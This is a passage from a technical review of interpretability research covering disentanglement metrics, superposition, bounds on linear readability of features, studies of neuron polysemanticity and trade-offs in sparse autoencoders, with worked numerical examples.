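These methods have a weakness even when the concepts are independent. The penalty applies to noisy codes drawn around the encoder's means, but people usually use the means themselves as the representation. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. As they strengthened the penalty, the total correlation of the noisy codes generally fell, but that of the means rose for nearly every method.

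Cheng, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations*, explain how an encoder's means can depend on one another even when its noisy codes are nearly independent. In their example, the second mean is always a tenth of the first, so the means have infinite total correlation. The encoder then adds noise to the second coordinate with a hundred times the variance of that coordinate's mean. This hides the relationship so well that the noisy codes have a total correlation of only about 0.007 bits. They suggest penalising the noise variance as well.

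*On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) proves that when concepts are dependent, a VAE with an independent prior can match the distribution of the data only with an entangled code. A disentangled model of people's bodies, for instance, would draw height and foot length independently and generate too many tall people with tiny feet. For the pictures of outdoor scenes, a model with the plain code and independent coordinates would make A and B disagree half the time instead of 10% of the time. Its average log-likelihood would be 0.53 bits per picture lower than that of a model with the difference code, a gap equal to the total correlation of the concepts.

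Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models to test whether other features of the methods would make up for this. In one dataset of simple 3D scenes, they linked an object's size to the viewing angle. With the strongest link, their measure of the pair's entanglement was 0.38, compared with 0.08 without a link. Under strong links, the models typically learned something close to the difference code, with one coordinate for movement along the trend and another for departures from it. Weak links did little harm. An SAE's sparsity penalty can similarly favour merging concepts that often occur together, although it doesn't require independence.

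The entangled models could still reconstruct combinations of size and angle that never occurred in training. Their two coordinates together encoded both concepts, although each coordinate mixed the two.

### Scores that mark down a correct code

Researchers who know the true concepts in a dataset can score a representation for disentanglement. Chen and colleagues introduced one of the most common scores, the mutual information gap (MIG). For each concept, it takes the information that the most informative coordinate carries about the concept, subtracts the information that the second most informative coordinate carries, and divides by the concept's entropy. The score is the average over concepts. If the concepts are independent, a perfect representation scores 1.

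In the plain code, the coordinate for A carries 1 bit about A and the coordinate for B carries 0.53 bits about it. The gap for A is therefore 0.47, and by symmetry so is the gap for B, so the plain code scores 0.47. In the difference code, the gap for A is 1 − 0 = 1, and the gap for B is 0.53, because the first coordinate carries 0.53 bits about B and D carries none. The average is 0.77. The MIG is therefore higher for the difference code, which has no coordinate for B, than for the plain code, which has one. The blank code also scores 0.77.

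The SAP score, which compares prediction errors instead of bits, has the same flaw. Predicting A from the wrong coordinate of the plain code gives an error only 10% of the time, so the plain code scores 0.10, while the difference code scores 0.45. *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning* (2020) warns that such scores assume that the concepts are independent.

Another common score, DCI disentanglement, is computed by training a model to predict each concept from all the coordinates, then measuring whether each coordinate matters for one concept or many. When one coordinate encodes a concept exactly, the model can ignore others that are only correlated with it, so dependence between concepts distorts this score less. But *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) questions whether any of the usual scores is reliable for correlated concepts.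 Its experiments, like those of Funke and colleagues, use correlated data for training and uncorrelated data for scoring. That works for artificial images, where the experimenter can generate any combination of concepts, but natural data may have too few examples of rare combinations.

### Minimality and sufficiency

Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, replace independence with conditions that dependent concepts can meet. Their example is fruit. A coordinate for shape will always carry information about colour, since most banana-shaped things are yellow, and a good definition shouldn't count this against it. They also consider nuisances, which are properties of the input that don't matter for the task, such as shadows. For a coordinate Zⱼ meant to describe the concept Yᵢ, they list four properties:

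- Factors-invariance: once Yᵢ is known, Zⱼ carries no further information about the other concepts.
- Nuisances-invariance: once Yᵢ is known, Zⱼ carries no information about the nuisances.
- Representations-invariance: once Zⱼ is known, the other coordinates add nothing about Yᵢ.
- Explicitness: the whole representation holds everything that the input X reveals about Yᵢ.

Two conditions together guarantee all four properties. A coordinate is minimal if I(Zⱼ; X | Yᵢ) = 0, meaning it carries no information about the input beyond its concept. It is sufficient if I(Yᵢ; X | Zⱼ) = 0, meaning it carries all the information the input contains about the concept. Almudévar and Ortega prove that minimality implies the first two properties and that sufficiency is equivalent to the last two.

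They describe minimality and sufficiency together as equivalent to the four properties, but minimality is stronger. Suppose colour and shadow are independent coin flips, and the coordinate for shape also records whether they match. Given the shape, this coordinate reveals nothing about colour alone or shadow alone, so both invariances hold. But the coordinate still contains a bit unrelated to shape, which minimality correctly rules out.

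Real networks meet these conditions only approximately, so the paper turns them into scores between 0 and 1:

minimality = I(Zⱼ; Yᵢ) / I(Zⱼ; X), sufficiency = I(Yᵢ; Zⱼ) / I(Yᵢ; X).

Minimality is the share of the coordinate's information that concerns the concept, and sufficiency is the share of the concept's information that the coordinate captures. The overall scores use each coordinate's best-matching concept and each concept's best-matching coordinate. The three codes for A and B score as follows.

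| Code | Total correlation (bits) | MIG | Minimality | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (A, B) | 0.53 | 0.47 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference (A, D) | 0 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Blank (A, constant) | 0 | 0.77 | undefined | 0.77 |

Almudévar and Ortega tested the scores on artificial codes for four concepts with five values each, varying how strongly the concepts depended on one another and how much each coordinate mixed them. Only minimality and sufficiency reached 1 for every unmixed code. MIG, SAP and two other scores never reached their maximum when dependence was strongest. Adding nuisance information to the coordinates lowered only the minimality score.

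They then trained 36 encoders on each of three image datasets, combining six network designs with six training methods, and recomputed every score while varying the dependence between concepts. Sufficiency best predicted how accurately a classifier could identify a concept from a single coordinate after 1,000 examples. It remained a good predictor as dependence grew, while the other scores became much worse predictors. This partly follows from the definition of sufficiency, which measures how much of a concept a single coordinate holds. The result for minimality is more informative. Minimality consistently correlated with a separate measure of whether changing one concept leaves the coordinates for the others unchanged, while most of the older scores correlated weakly or even negatively with that measure.

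Both scores require labels for every concept, and for continuous coordinates they also depend on how finely one divides the values. Finer intervals can keep increasing a coordinate's entropy, but its information about a yes-or-no concept cannot exceed 1 bit, so minimality tends to fall.

Almudévar and Ortega also want a code with a fixed amount of mixing to score higher when the concepts are more dependent, because a shape coordinate that encodes colour as well then still mostly carries information about shape. Not everyone will accept this choice, since someone who wants to predict how the model will treat a yellow strawberry should care about the mixing however rare such fruit is. Testing the model on data without the usual correlations, as Funke and colleagues do, is more direct for that purpose.

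### Information that no single unit carries

The difference code keeps all the information about B, but neither of its coordinates is sufficient for B. The second concept in the parity code for 20 concepts, T, is an extreme case. T holds when exactly one of the first two units is on (exclusive-or, or XOR), so each unit alone carries 0 bits about T, while the two together carry 1 bit.

Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer proposed in 2010, separates such cases. It divides the information that two units S₁ and S₂ carry about a target T into four parts. Each unit may have unique information, the two may hold the same information redundantly, and some information may be synergistic, meaning that it is available only from both together. A unit's own mutual information with T is its unique part plus the redundant part, so

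I(T; S₁, S₂) − I(T; S₁) − I(T; S₂) = synergy − redundancy.

For XOR this is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit. In general, mutual information gives three equations for four unknowns. Solving them requires adding a definition of redundancy, and researchers have proposed several that give different results.

For the simple codes above, it is enough to assume that no part is negative. In the plain code, the two coordinates hold 0.53 bits about B redundantly, and the second holds the other 0.47 bits uniquely. The difference code makes the coordinates independent, which removes this harmless redundancy but makes the 0.47 bits synergistic, so a reader needs both coordinates to get them.

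Ehrlich and colleagues extend this to whole layers. Their representational complexity, C, is the average number of neurons one must observe together to obtain a piece of the information about a target. For each part of the decomposition, they find the smallest group of neurons that provides it, then average the group sizes, weighting each by the number of bits in that part. If every label has its own neuron, C = 1. Sixteen labels written as binary numbers on four neurons give C = 1.67. For XOR on two neurons with eight levels each, C is 1.89 instead of 2 because of their definition of redundancy.

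They applied the measure to small classifiers with a few levels per neuron. In a network for handwritten digits, C fell during training and from each of the last hidden layers to the next. In an image classifier, it rose briefly and then approached 1. When they trained the digit network to output the digit in binary, which has C = 1.46, the hidden layers ended up simpler than the required output. These networks therefore learned to store the label information mostly in single neurons, although the training objective did not directly require this of their hidden layers.

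It is not known how far this extends to large networks. The number of parts is 7,579 for five neurons and more than 7.8 million for six, so Ehrlich and colleagues could compute C exactly only for layers of up to five neurons. For wider layers, they merged neurons into groups of d and proved that the true value lies between the grouped value and d times that value. The uncertainty is a factor of two when ten neurons are paired up, but a factor of 200 when a layer of 1,000 neurons is divided into five groups, which is too large to be useful. Measuring a random sample of neurons gives no bound, because a neuron outside the sample might hold by itself information that the sampled neurons hold only jointly.

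The finding about layers also depends on the definition. An alternative measure by Reing and colleagues, which is easier to compute, fell early in training but did not decline steadily from layer to layer. C concerns only the label, and a neuron can carry label information that is easy to read while mixing many other concepts.

### Which code unlabelled data can identify

Locatello and colleagues proved the best-known impossibility theorem about disentanglement, which does not involve lost information. They assume that the true concepts are independent and continuous, which removes the conflict with independent coordinates. They show that infinitely many other codes then have the same distribution, with every coordinate depending on every concept. A learner that sees only unlabelled data therefore cannot tell which code is right.

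For example, if two concepts C₁ and C₂ are independent Gaussians with equal variance, rotating them by 45 degrees gives new coordinates, (C₁ + C₂)/√2 and (C₁ − C₂)/√2, that are also independent Gaussians with the same variance. A decoder that first undoes the rotation produces exactly the same images. The same method works for other continuous distributions if one transforms each concept into a Gaussian, rotates, and transforms back. Yes-or-no concepts can have the same problem. If A and B are independent fair coin flips, so are A and "B differs from A".

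All these codes are lossless and hold the same number of bits. One of them is perfectly disentangled, but the theorem shows that independence cannot single it out. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that even infinite data would not help. Dependent concepts are harder in one respect, because Träuble and colleagues' result implies that an independent prior favours an entangled code over the disentangled one.

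The theorem covers arbitrary data and arbitrary models, so particular methods may still succeed on particular data. Locatello and colleagues found in their experiments that the random starting point and the strength of the penalty mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to identify the good models without labels. In *Towards Better Understanding of Disentangled Representations via Mutual Information*, Yang, Bi and colleagues (2019) attribute some of the partial success of VAEs to the independent noise that the encoder adds to each coordinate. Independent noise gives the individual coordinates a special status that a rotation would destroy. When they made the noise correlated, the codes became much more entangled.

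Several further assumptions make the right code identifiable. If the data are a linear mixture of independent, non-Gaussian concepts, independent component analysis recovers the concepts up to order and scale. For nonlinear mixtures, Yang and colleagues recount a proof by Khemakhem and colleagues that observing an extra variable, such as a class label or the time of a recording, can be enough. The concepts must be independent once this variable is known, and their distributions must change with it in enough different ways. The concepts may still be dependent overall, so this result covers some of the correlations found in real data.

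Training on pairs of images that differ in a single concept also helps. Träuble and colleagues did this without identifying the concept, and the resulting codes were often perfectly disentangled, even when concepts were strongly correlated. Labels can also reduce entanglement after training. When size and viewing angle were most strongly correlated, 100 labelled images, less than 0.02% of the dataset, reduced the pair's entanglement from 0.38 to 0.17.

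## Storing more concepts than there are neurons

A layer with fewer neurons than concepts cannot give each concept its own coordinate, even when the concepts are independent. For example, the largest dictionary of Templeton and colleagues has 33 million features, far more than the number of neurons in any layer of a current language model. Superposition fits the extra concepts in by letting their directions overlap. The overlap does little harm while few concepts are active at once, but it limits what a simple decoder can recover.

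### Five concepts on two neurons

A layer with two neurons can represent five concepts as arrows of length 1 from the origin, spaced 72 degrees apart in a plane whose axes are the two neurons. The layer's activity is the sum of the arrows for the concepts that are present. The test for each concept is the dot product of the activity with that concept's arrow. If only concept 1 is present, the results are 1 for concept 1, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. Subtracting 0.31 from every result and replacing negative numbers with zero leaves 0.69 for concept 1 and zero for the others. This correctly identifies the concept, although its value is too low.

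Researchers call the unwanted responses interference. When two concepts are present, the result depends on which two they are. For the neighbours 1 and 2, the same procedure returns exactly 1 for each and 0 for every other concept. For concepts 1 and 3, whose arrows largely cancel, it returns 0 for both and 0.31 for concept 2, which is absent but lies between them. If each concept independently occurs in one input in a hundred, two non-neighbours appear together in only about one input in 2,000.

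Elhage and colleagues showed in 2022, in *Toy Models of Superposition*, that small networks learn arrangements like this. Their networks squeeze M feature values f into N neurons and then try to rebuild them:

x = Wf, f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b),

where N is smaller than M and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared errors, weighted by each feature's importance. As Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, recount, the networks packed more features into the same neurons when each feature was more often zero. The ReLU was essential, because it removes small interference, as in the pentagon.

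*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), gives an even smaller example, with two features on one neuron. Suppose the neuron's activity is f₁ − f₂, and each feature is independently 1 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest. Reading positive activity as f₁ and negative activity as f₂ fails only when both features are present, and misses about 1% of each feature's variance. The best linear estimate of each feature misses half, because half of the neuron's variance comes from the other feature.

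Superposition makes neurons polysemantic, but so does rotating perpendicular feature directions away from the neurons' axes. Polysemantic neurons are therefore not proof of superposition, so Shi and colleagues define it by the directions. These must overlap, and a reader of a specified kind must still be able to recover each feature to within a specified error.

### How many neurons the bits require

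Suppose a model has a million concepts, and 100 of them are active on a given input. Naming the active ones takes

log₂ C(1,000,000, 100) ≈ 1,470 bits,

where C(1,000,000, 100) is the number of ways to choose 100 items out of a million. At 3.3 bits per neuron, the limit for outputs between −1 and 1 with noise of 0.1, the layer needs only about 440 neurons, or one for every 2,300 concepts. A code that achieves this could be as hard to read as the scrambled code for 20 concepts, however.

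Compressed sensing, a theory that Candès, Tao, Donoho and others developed in the 2000s, gives a more practical figure. The activity is again a sum of feature directions, x = Az, where the columns of the matrix A are the directions and z lists the m feature values, at most k of which are non-zero. To recover z, a reader who knows A finds the list z′ with the smallest sum of absolute values that satisfies Az′ = x. With a suitable A, this method recovers every z with at most k non-zero values exactly, from a number of neurons proportional to k log(m/k). For k = 100 and m = 1,000,000, k ln(m/k) is about 921, so the number of neurons is a constant times 921.

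For each input, this reader has to solve an optimisation problem with a million unknowns. A linear probe or a neuron in the next layer only takes a weighted sum of the activity and possibly applies a threshold.

### What a linear reader needs

In February 2026, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separated two claims that researchers had often treated as equivalent. Features are linearly represented if the activity is a sum x = Σ zⱼaⱼ, in which each feature has a representation vector aⱼ. They are linearly accessible if each feature also has a probe vector bᵢ whose dot product with x equals zᵢ to within an error ε. The reading for feature i is

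bᵢ·x = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + Σ zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ),

where the sum runs over the other active features and is the interference. Garg and colleagues ask how many neurons d a layer needs if the error must stay below ε for every input with at most k active features, with values between −1 and 1. They prove that

d = O(k² log m / ε²) neurons suffice, and

d = Ω((k² / log k) · log(m/k)) are necessary,

where O and Ω leave out constant factors, and the constant in the lower bound depends on ε. Compressed sensing needs a number of neurons roughly proportional to k, while a linear reader needs nearly k².

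The upper bound uses random directions. Each coordinate of every vector aᵢ is +1/√d or −1/√d, chosen at random, and the same vector is used as the probe. Two such vectors typically have a dot product of size about 1/√d. With about (4k²/ε²) ln m neurons, some choice of signs keeps all the dot products between different vectors below ε/k, so k active features cannot cause an error larger than ε. For a million features with ten active and ε = 0.5, this takes about 22,100 neurons, and each doubling of the number of features adds only about 1,100 more. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of neurons as long as k stays fixed.

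When a hundred features are active, the construction needs 2.2 million neurons, more than twice as many as giving each of the million features its own neuron.

The lower bound's formula gives exactly 20,000 for k = 100 and m = 1,000,000, ignoring the unknown constant, but the theorem applies only when ε exceeds √5·k^(3/2)/√m, which is 2.2 here. An error that large would be larger than the values themselves. At ε = 0.5, the theorem covers a million features only if at most 36 are active. A version for yes-or-no features has a looser stated condition, but its proof needs more than about four million features when k = 100.

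A cruder argument does cover this case. Put the numbers bᵢ·aⱼ in a table with a million rows and columns. The table's rank, the number of independent directions among its rows, is at most d. With ε = 0.5, divide each row by its diagonal entry, which is at least 0.5. The 100 largest other entries in the row must now add up to less than 1 in absolute value, since an input could contain exactly those features with the least favourable signs. Every remaining entry is then below 0.01. The squares in a row therefore add up to less than 1 + 1 + 1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 102. The rank of a table is at least the square of its diagonal sum divided by the sum of all its squared entries, so

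d ≥ 1,000,000² / (102 × 1,000,000) ≈ 9,800.

A linear reader thus needs at least 9,800 neurons, about 22 times as many as the bits require.

### The proof of the lower bound

Garg and colleagues prove the sharper bound, which keeps growing with the number of features, by contradiction. They start from a theorem of Alon (2003) that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and small numbers elsewhere must have high rank. It follows that if the layer has too few neurons, some probe responds to another feature with a strength above ε/k. One such response is not enough for a contradiction, because it takes k of them in the same direction to exceed the permitted error, so the proof has to show that some probe has that many.

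The proof applies Alon's theorem to every group of r = m/(4k + 1) features, which is about 24,400 for a million features with ten active. Each group must contain an interfering pair. In a graph with a point for each feature and a line between every two features that interfere, every group of r points therefore contains at least one line. Turán's theorem limits how many lines a graph can have if no r of its points are all joined to one another. Applied to the pairs that do not interfere, it implies that the graph of interfering pairs has at least m²/(2r) − m/2 lines.

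Dividing these lines among the m probes shows that at least one probe responds too strongly to 2k or more other features, and at least k of those responses have the same sign. An input with exactly k of those same-sign features active pushes the probe's reading past ε even though its own feature is absent, which contradicts the assumption that the layer has enough neurons.

### What the gap means for a reader

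A layer can encode features so that compressed sensing recovers all of them exactly, yet still have too few neurons for any set of linear probes to read them all reliably. The layer then retains all the Shannon information about the features, but the information usable by linear probes is limited.

Adding a bias and a ReLU to the probe doesn't remove the limit. Garg and colleagues prove that if such a probe can always tell whether a yes-or-no feature is present, a plain weighted sum with a threshold can too. The ReLU in the pentagon improves the recovered values, but the dot products alone identify a single concept. The result matters for SAEs because a standard SAE encoder consists of such probes.

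Interference also depends on the angle between one feature's probe and another feature's representation vector, so the representation vectors can overlap a lot. Suppose "cat" has the vector (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.6, 0.8). The probes (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) read both features without error, because each probe is perpendicular to the other feature's vector. Garg and colleagues construct layers in which nearly all representation vectors point the same way and linear probes still work. This requires long vectors, because if all probes and representation vectors have length 1 and the errors are small, each feature's probe must point almost the same way as its representation vector, and different features must be nearly perpendicular. In an SAE, the encoder weights correspond to probes and the decoder weights to representation vectors, so neither has to give a feature's one true direction.

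A network might decode its features with a better method than an SAE uses. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, cites a proof that transformers, the usual design for language models, can run iterative decoding algorithms over several layers. A model that did this could store features more densely than a standard SAE can read, but the proof doesn't establish how much trained models do it. Vompa also proposes an SAE that corrects its estimate over several steps, based on what it has not yet reconstructed.

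The next layer doesn't need to read every feature either. Garg and colleagues note that a layer with d₂ neurons has only d₂ linear probes, so it can't extract a million features one by one. Computing something new from stored features can require additional neurons. According to Shi and colleagues, Adler and Shavit proved in 2024 that, for some families of sparse logical tasks, a network able to compute any task in the family needs more neurons than it takes to store the answers.

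### Allowing rare failures

The k² arises because Garg and colleagues require success on every combination of features, including the one with the worst total interference. In September 2026, Vompa analyzed the case where a small chance of failure is acceptable. With random directions, each active feature adds interference of about 1/√d with a random sign. These terms mostly cancel, so k features typically cause an error of √(k/d) instead of k/√d. Keeping √(k/d) below a fixed tolerance requires d to grow in proportion to k.

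If there is no other noise, Vompa's guarantee requires

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ),

where δ is the permitted probability that any feature's error exceeds ε. For k = 100, m = 1,000,000, ε = 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, this comes to about 15,300 neurons. With 200 active features it comes to about 30,600, while the rank argument shows that a guarantee for every combination would take at least 37,000. At that point, accepting rare failures gives a layer that no worst-case design can match.

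Vompa ran 40,000 trials for each of many settings, with up to 24 active features, 4,096 features in total and 512 neurons. An estimate that treated the interference as Gaussian closely matched the observed failure rate in settings where decoding usually succeeded. The guarantee is more conservative than that estimate, so fewer neurons than it requires may be enough in practice.

The 1% is an average over random directions as well as over feature values. Any particular layer may have combinations that fail every time, and directions in trained networks aren't random. Vompa cites evidence that concepts which often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar directions. This similarity helps a reader on familiar inputs but may mislead one on "Christmas in July", so the errors may concentrate on unusual combinations.

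### Measuring how crowded a layer is

The bounds take the number of features as given, but in a real network nobody knows it. Bereska and colleagues estimate it by training an SAE on a layer and calculating each SAE feature's share pᵢ of the total activation over many inputs. The number of effective features is

F = e^H, with H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

If four features have equal shares, F is 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is 2.6. Their measure of superposition is the ratio of F to the number of neurons.

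They tested this on 100 toy models that squeeze 20 features into five neurons, where the true overlaps are visible in the weights. The SAE's estimate correlated at 0.94 with the value calculated from the weights. On a network trained to check whether sets of bits contain an odd or even number of ones, the count levelled off as the SAE's dictionary grew, if the sparsity penalty was strong enough. With a weak penalty, the count kept rising because the SAE split single features into ever finer ones.

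In the small language model Pythia-70M, an early MLP layer (a layer made of conventional neurons) had the highest count. About 21,000 SAE features were active there at some point. Bereska and colleagues report 5,600 effective features in one part of their paper and 10,000 in another, and the higher figure is 20 times the layer's width. Networks trained to sort or reverse sequences showed no superposition by this measure. Their performance collapsed when the researchers compressed them below about one neuron per effective feature, probably because these tasks keep most features active, which causes too much interference.

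The measure also gave mixed evidence on whether superposition makes networks easy to fool with small changes to their inputs. If it does, training a network to resist such changes should always reduce the count. This training reduced the count by as much as 60% in classifiers with ten classes, but raised it in classifiers with two classes, sometimes doubling it.

Bereska and colleagues describe F as the minimum number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, and cite Shannon's coding theorem. That theorem gives the number of bits, log₂ F, needed to name one feature drawn with probabilities pᵢ, but doesn't by itself give a number of neurons. F also ignores how many features are active together. A thousand equally used features give F = 1,000 whether one or a hundred are active at a time, but the number of neurons a linear reader needs can differ enormously between those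 cases. The measure is more useful for comparing layers analysed with the same kind of SAE than for testing the bounds.

### Polysemantic neurons as parts of a code

Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, calculate how much of a neuron an ideal code would spend on each feature. If a feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a value worth H bits, the share is

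R = (1 − S) + h(S)/H,

where the first term pays for the value and the second for recording whether the feature is active. For a feature that is active on 1% of inputs and has 16-bit values, R is 0.015, which would allow about 66 features per neuron. The formula fits the toy models of Elhage and colleagues fairly well, apart from stretches in which the networks settled on a less efficient arrangement. It assumes an ideal decoder, so it says nothing about whether a linear reader could keep up.

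Marshall and Kirchner also describe a reason for polysemantic neurons that is unrelated to a shortage of space. Dropout, a common training method, switches off a random fraction D of the neurons in a layer. A code with no redundancy loses that fraction of its remaining capacity at every layer, so it retains (1 − D)ⁿ after n layers, which is 35% for D = 0.1 and ten layers. A code that spreads each feature over several neurons can correct the errors and keep 90% of its capacity throughout. However, this spreading makes individual neurons harder to interpret, and the redundancy leaves less room for other features. In experiments by Bereska and colleagues, dropout cut the number of effective features by up to half.

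Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, find codes of this kind in the weights of small trained networks. In their theory of feature channel coding, a network computes each feature on its own set of neurons. For example, neurons 4 and 10 might each compute ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1) to detect that inputs x₃ and x₆ are both on. Suppose neurons 4 and 7 also detect that x₂ and x₄ are both on. If only x₂ and x₃ are on, neuron 4 fires falsely, but neurons 7 and 10 do not fire. Neuron 4's output alone does not show which feature, if any, is present, but somebody who knew both codes could see from the three neurons that neither is.

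Such codes work only while they overlap little, which limits how many fit into a layer. As Adler and colleagues gave the networks longer logical formulas to learn, the codes stopped fitting and accuracy broke down. The networks did not seem to find another method. This evidence comes from small networks and logical formulas, but it shows that people can fully work out some computations that use polysemantic neurons.

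### Neurons that are cleaner than expected

These theories grew out of the belief that single neurons are mostly unreadable. Anthropic (2023) described a neuron in an image model that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Several studies from 2026 suggest that such neurons are less typical than researchers had thought. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons describe a language model's activity as sparsely as SAE features do.

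In October, Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the standard examples of polysemantic neurons. On this account, a network short of neurons learns coarser concepts, for example by using one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated concepts in one neuron. Many concepts that appear to be mixed in a neuron are also related through the way the neuron developed. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself".

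Cammarata stresses that the 90% depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation one includes. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested how much the weak activations matter in a model that sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in those groups raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9%. Neuron descriptions written by AI agents made it possible to tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

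In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026), Shone and Dunlap examined what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires in two seemingly unrelated contexts, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both it helps to produce "John". A neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions, so the 1% figure doesn't measure how many neurons are polysemantic.

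In a second article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected readable neurons that generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

A model with readable neurons may still use many of them on each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many MLP neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

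These findings are consistent with the bounds, which give the number of neurons a layer needs to store a given number of linearly readable features. If Cammarata is right that networks merge related concepts when space is short, a layer may have about as many features as neurons, and the bounds are then easy to meet. The findings do rule out the random directions used in the proofs for most MLP neurons. With those directions, every neuron would respond equally strongly to every concept instead of having one main role.

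Weaker overlap is harder to rule out. A linear readout can work with interference of up to ε/k from every other feature, so neurons in a layer with superposition could each have one strong response and many faint, unrelated ones. Estimates based mainly on strong activations would miss most of the faint responses.

Superposition could also occur between the MLP layers even if every neuron is clean. Shone and Dunlap describe how each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, the vector that later layers read. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million MLP neurons but only a few thousand residual stream coordinates, so the neurons' vectors cannot all be perpendicular. If 286,000 neurons matter on a single token, no decoder can work out all their activations from the final residual stream alone, because it would have 286,000 unknowns and only a few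 thousand equations. Reading the neurons directly gives their activations before the network adds them together.

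## What single-concept features cost a sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are commonly used to separate the overlapping vectors in a residual stream, but their training doesn't directly reward features that each represent one concept. Mencattini and colleagues ask how much accuracy or brevity an SAE has to give up if its features are required to do so.

### A budget for mixed features

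In their sender-receiver picture, the rate R is the average number of active features and the distortion D is the mean squared error. To specify the true concepts, they assume a simple model of the data. Each of n concepts has a direction vₗ and is either present (cₗ = 1) or absent (cₗ = 0). The layer's activity is the sum of the directions of the concepts present,

x = Σ cₗvₗ,

and a probability distribution gives the frequency of each combination of concepts.

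Their measure of polysemanticity compares the direction dᵢ of each of the SAE's m features with every concept direction and keeps the best match:

P = (1/m) Σᵢ (1 − maxₗ cos²(dᵢ, vₗ)).

A feature that points exactly along one concept adds nothing to P. If the concepts are perpendicular, a feature halfway between two of them scores 1/2, and an even mixture of ten of them scores 0.9. P does not measure the overall quality of a dictionary, because it would be zero even if every feature pointed along the same concept.

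The rate-distortion-polysemanticity function is the lowest rate that any SAE θ in a chosen class can reach while staying within both of the other budgets:

R\*(D₀, P₀) = min { R(θ) : D(θ) ≤ D₀ and P(θ) ≤ P₀ }.

The first theorem is that tightening P₀ cannot lower this rate or the smallest distortion at a fixed rate. Every SAE that meets the stricter budget also meets the looser one, so the stricter minimum is taken over a subset. The same argument works for any extra requirement, however arbitrary, and it doesn't show that either minimum must rise.

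The theorem also compares SAEs only within one class. A wider dictionary or a new design belongs to a different class with its own frontier. Mencattini and colleagues go further than the theorem when they conclude that reducing polysemanticity without a trade-off requires changing the training data rather than the architecture or the optimiser.

### Rate and distortion add up to a constant

The sharper results need stronger assumptions. The concept directions are perpendicular, the SAE has no bias terms, and every reconstruction contains each concept at full strength or not at all. A monosemantic SAE that never reports an absent concept then has two options for each concept in the input. It can activate the matching feature, which adds 1 to the rate, or leave the concept out, which adds 1 to the squared error. Averaging over inputs gives

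R + D = average number of concepts present.

If inputs contain 12 concepts on average and the SAE activates 8 features, its error is 4. A concept without its own feature adds its full probability to the error. Since monosemantic SAEs can only include or omit whole concepts, their frontier is a staircase instead of a smooth curve.

A polysemantic SAE can do better than this one-for-one exchange, because a single active feature can remove two units of error.

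### When a merged feature gives a lower error

Suppose a layer represents three concepts found in recipes, pepper (i), salt (j) and price (k), and an SAE has only two features. The best monosemantic SAE leaves out pepper, the rarest concept. The alternative SAE has a feature for price and a merged feature that fires when salt and pepper are both present and adds both of their directions. The table gives made-up probabilities for each combination of concepts and the squared error of both SAEs.

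| Concepts present | Probability | Error with salt and price features | Error with merged and price features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| Pepper | 0.03 | 1 | 1 |
| Salt | 0.04 | 0 | 1 |
| Price | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Pepper and salt | 0.10 | 1 | 0 |
| Pepper and price | 0.02 | 1 | 1 |
| Salt and price | 0.03 | 0 | 1 |
| All three | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average error** | | **0.20** | **0.12** |

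The errors differ in four rows. Merging gives the lower average if

pᵢⱼ + pᵢⱼₖ > pⱼ + pⱼₖ,

where each p is the probability of exactly that combination. Here the left side is 0.15 and the right side is 0.07. The merged version also has a lower rate, 0.45 active features per input against 0.52. Its polysemanticity is 0.25 instead of zero.

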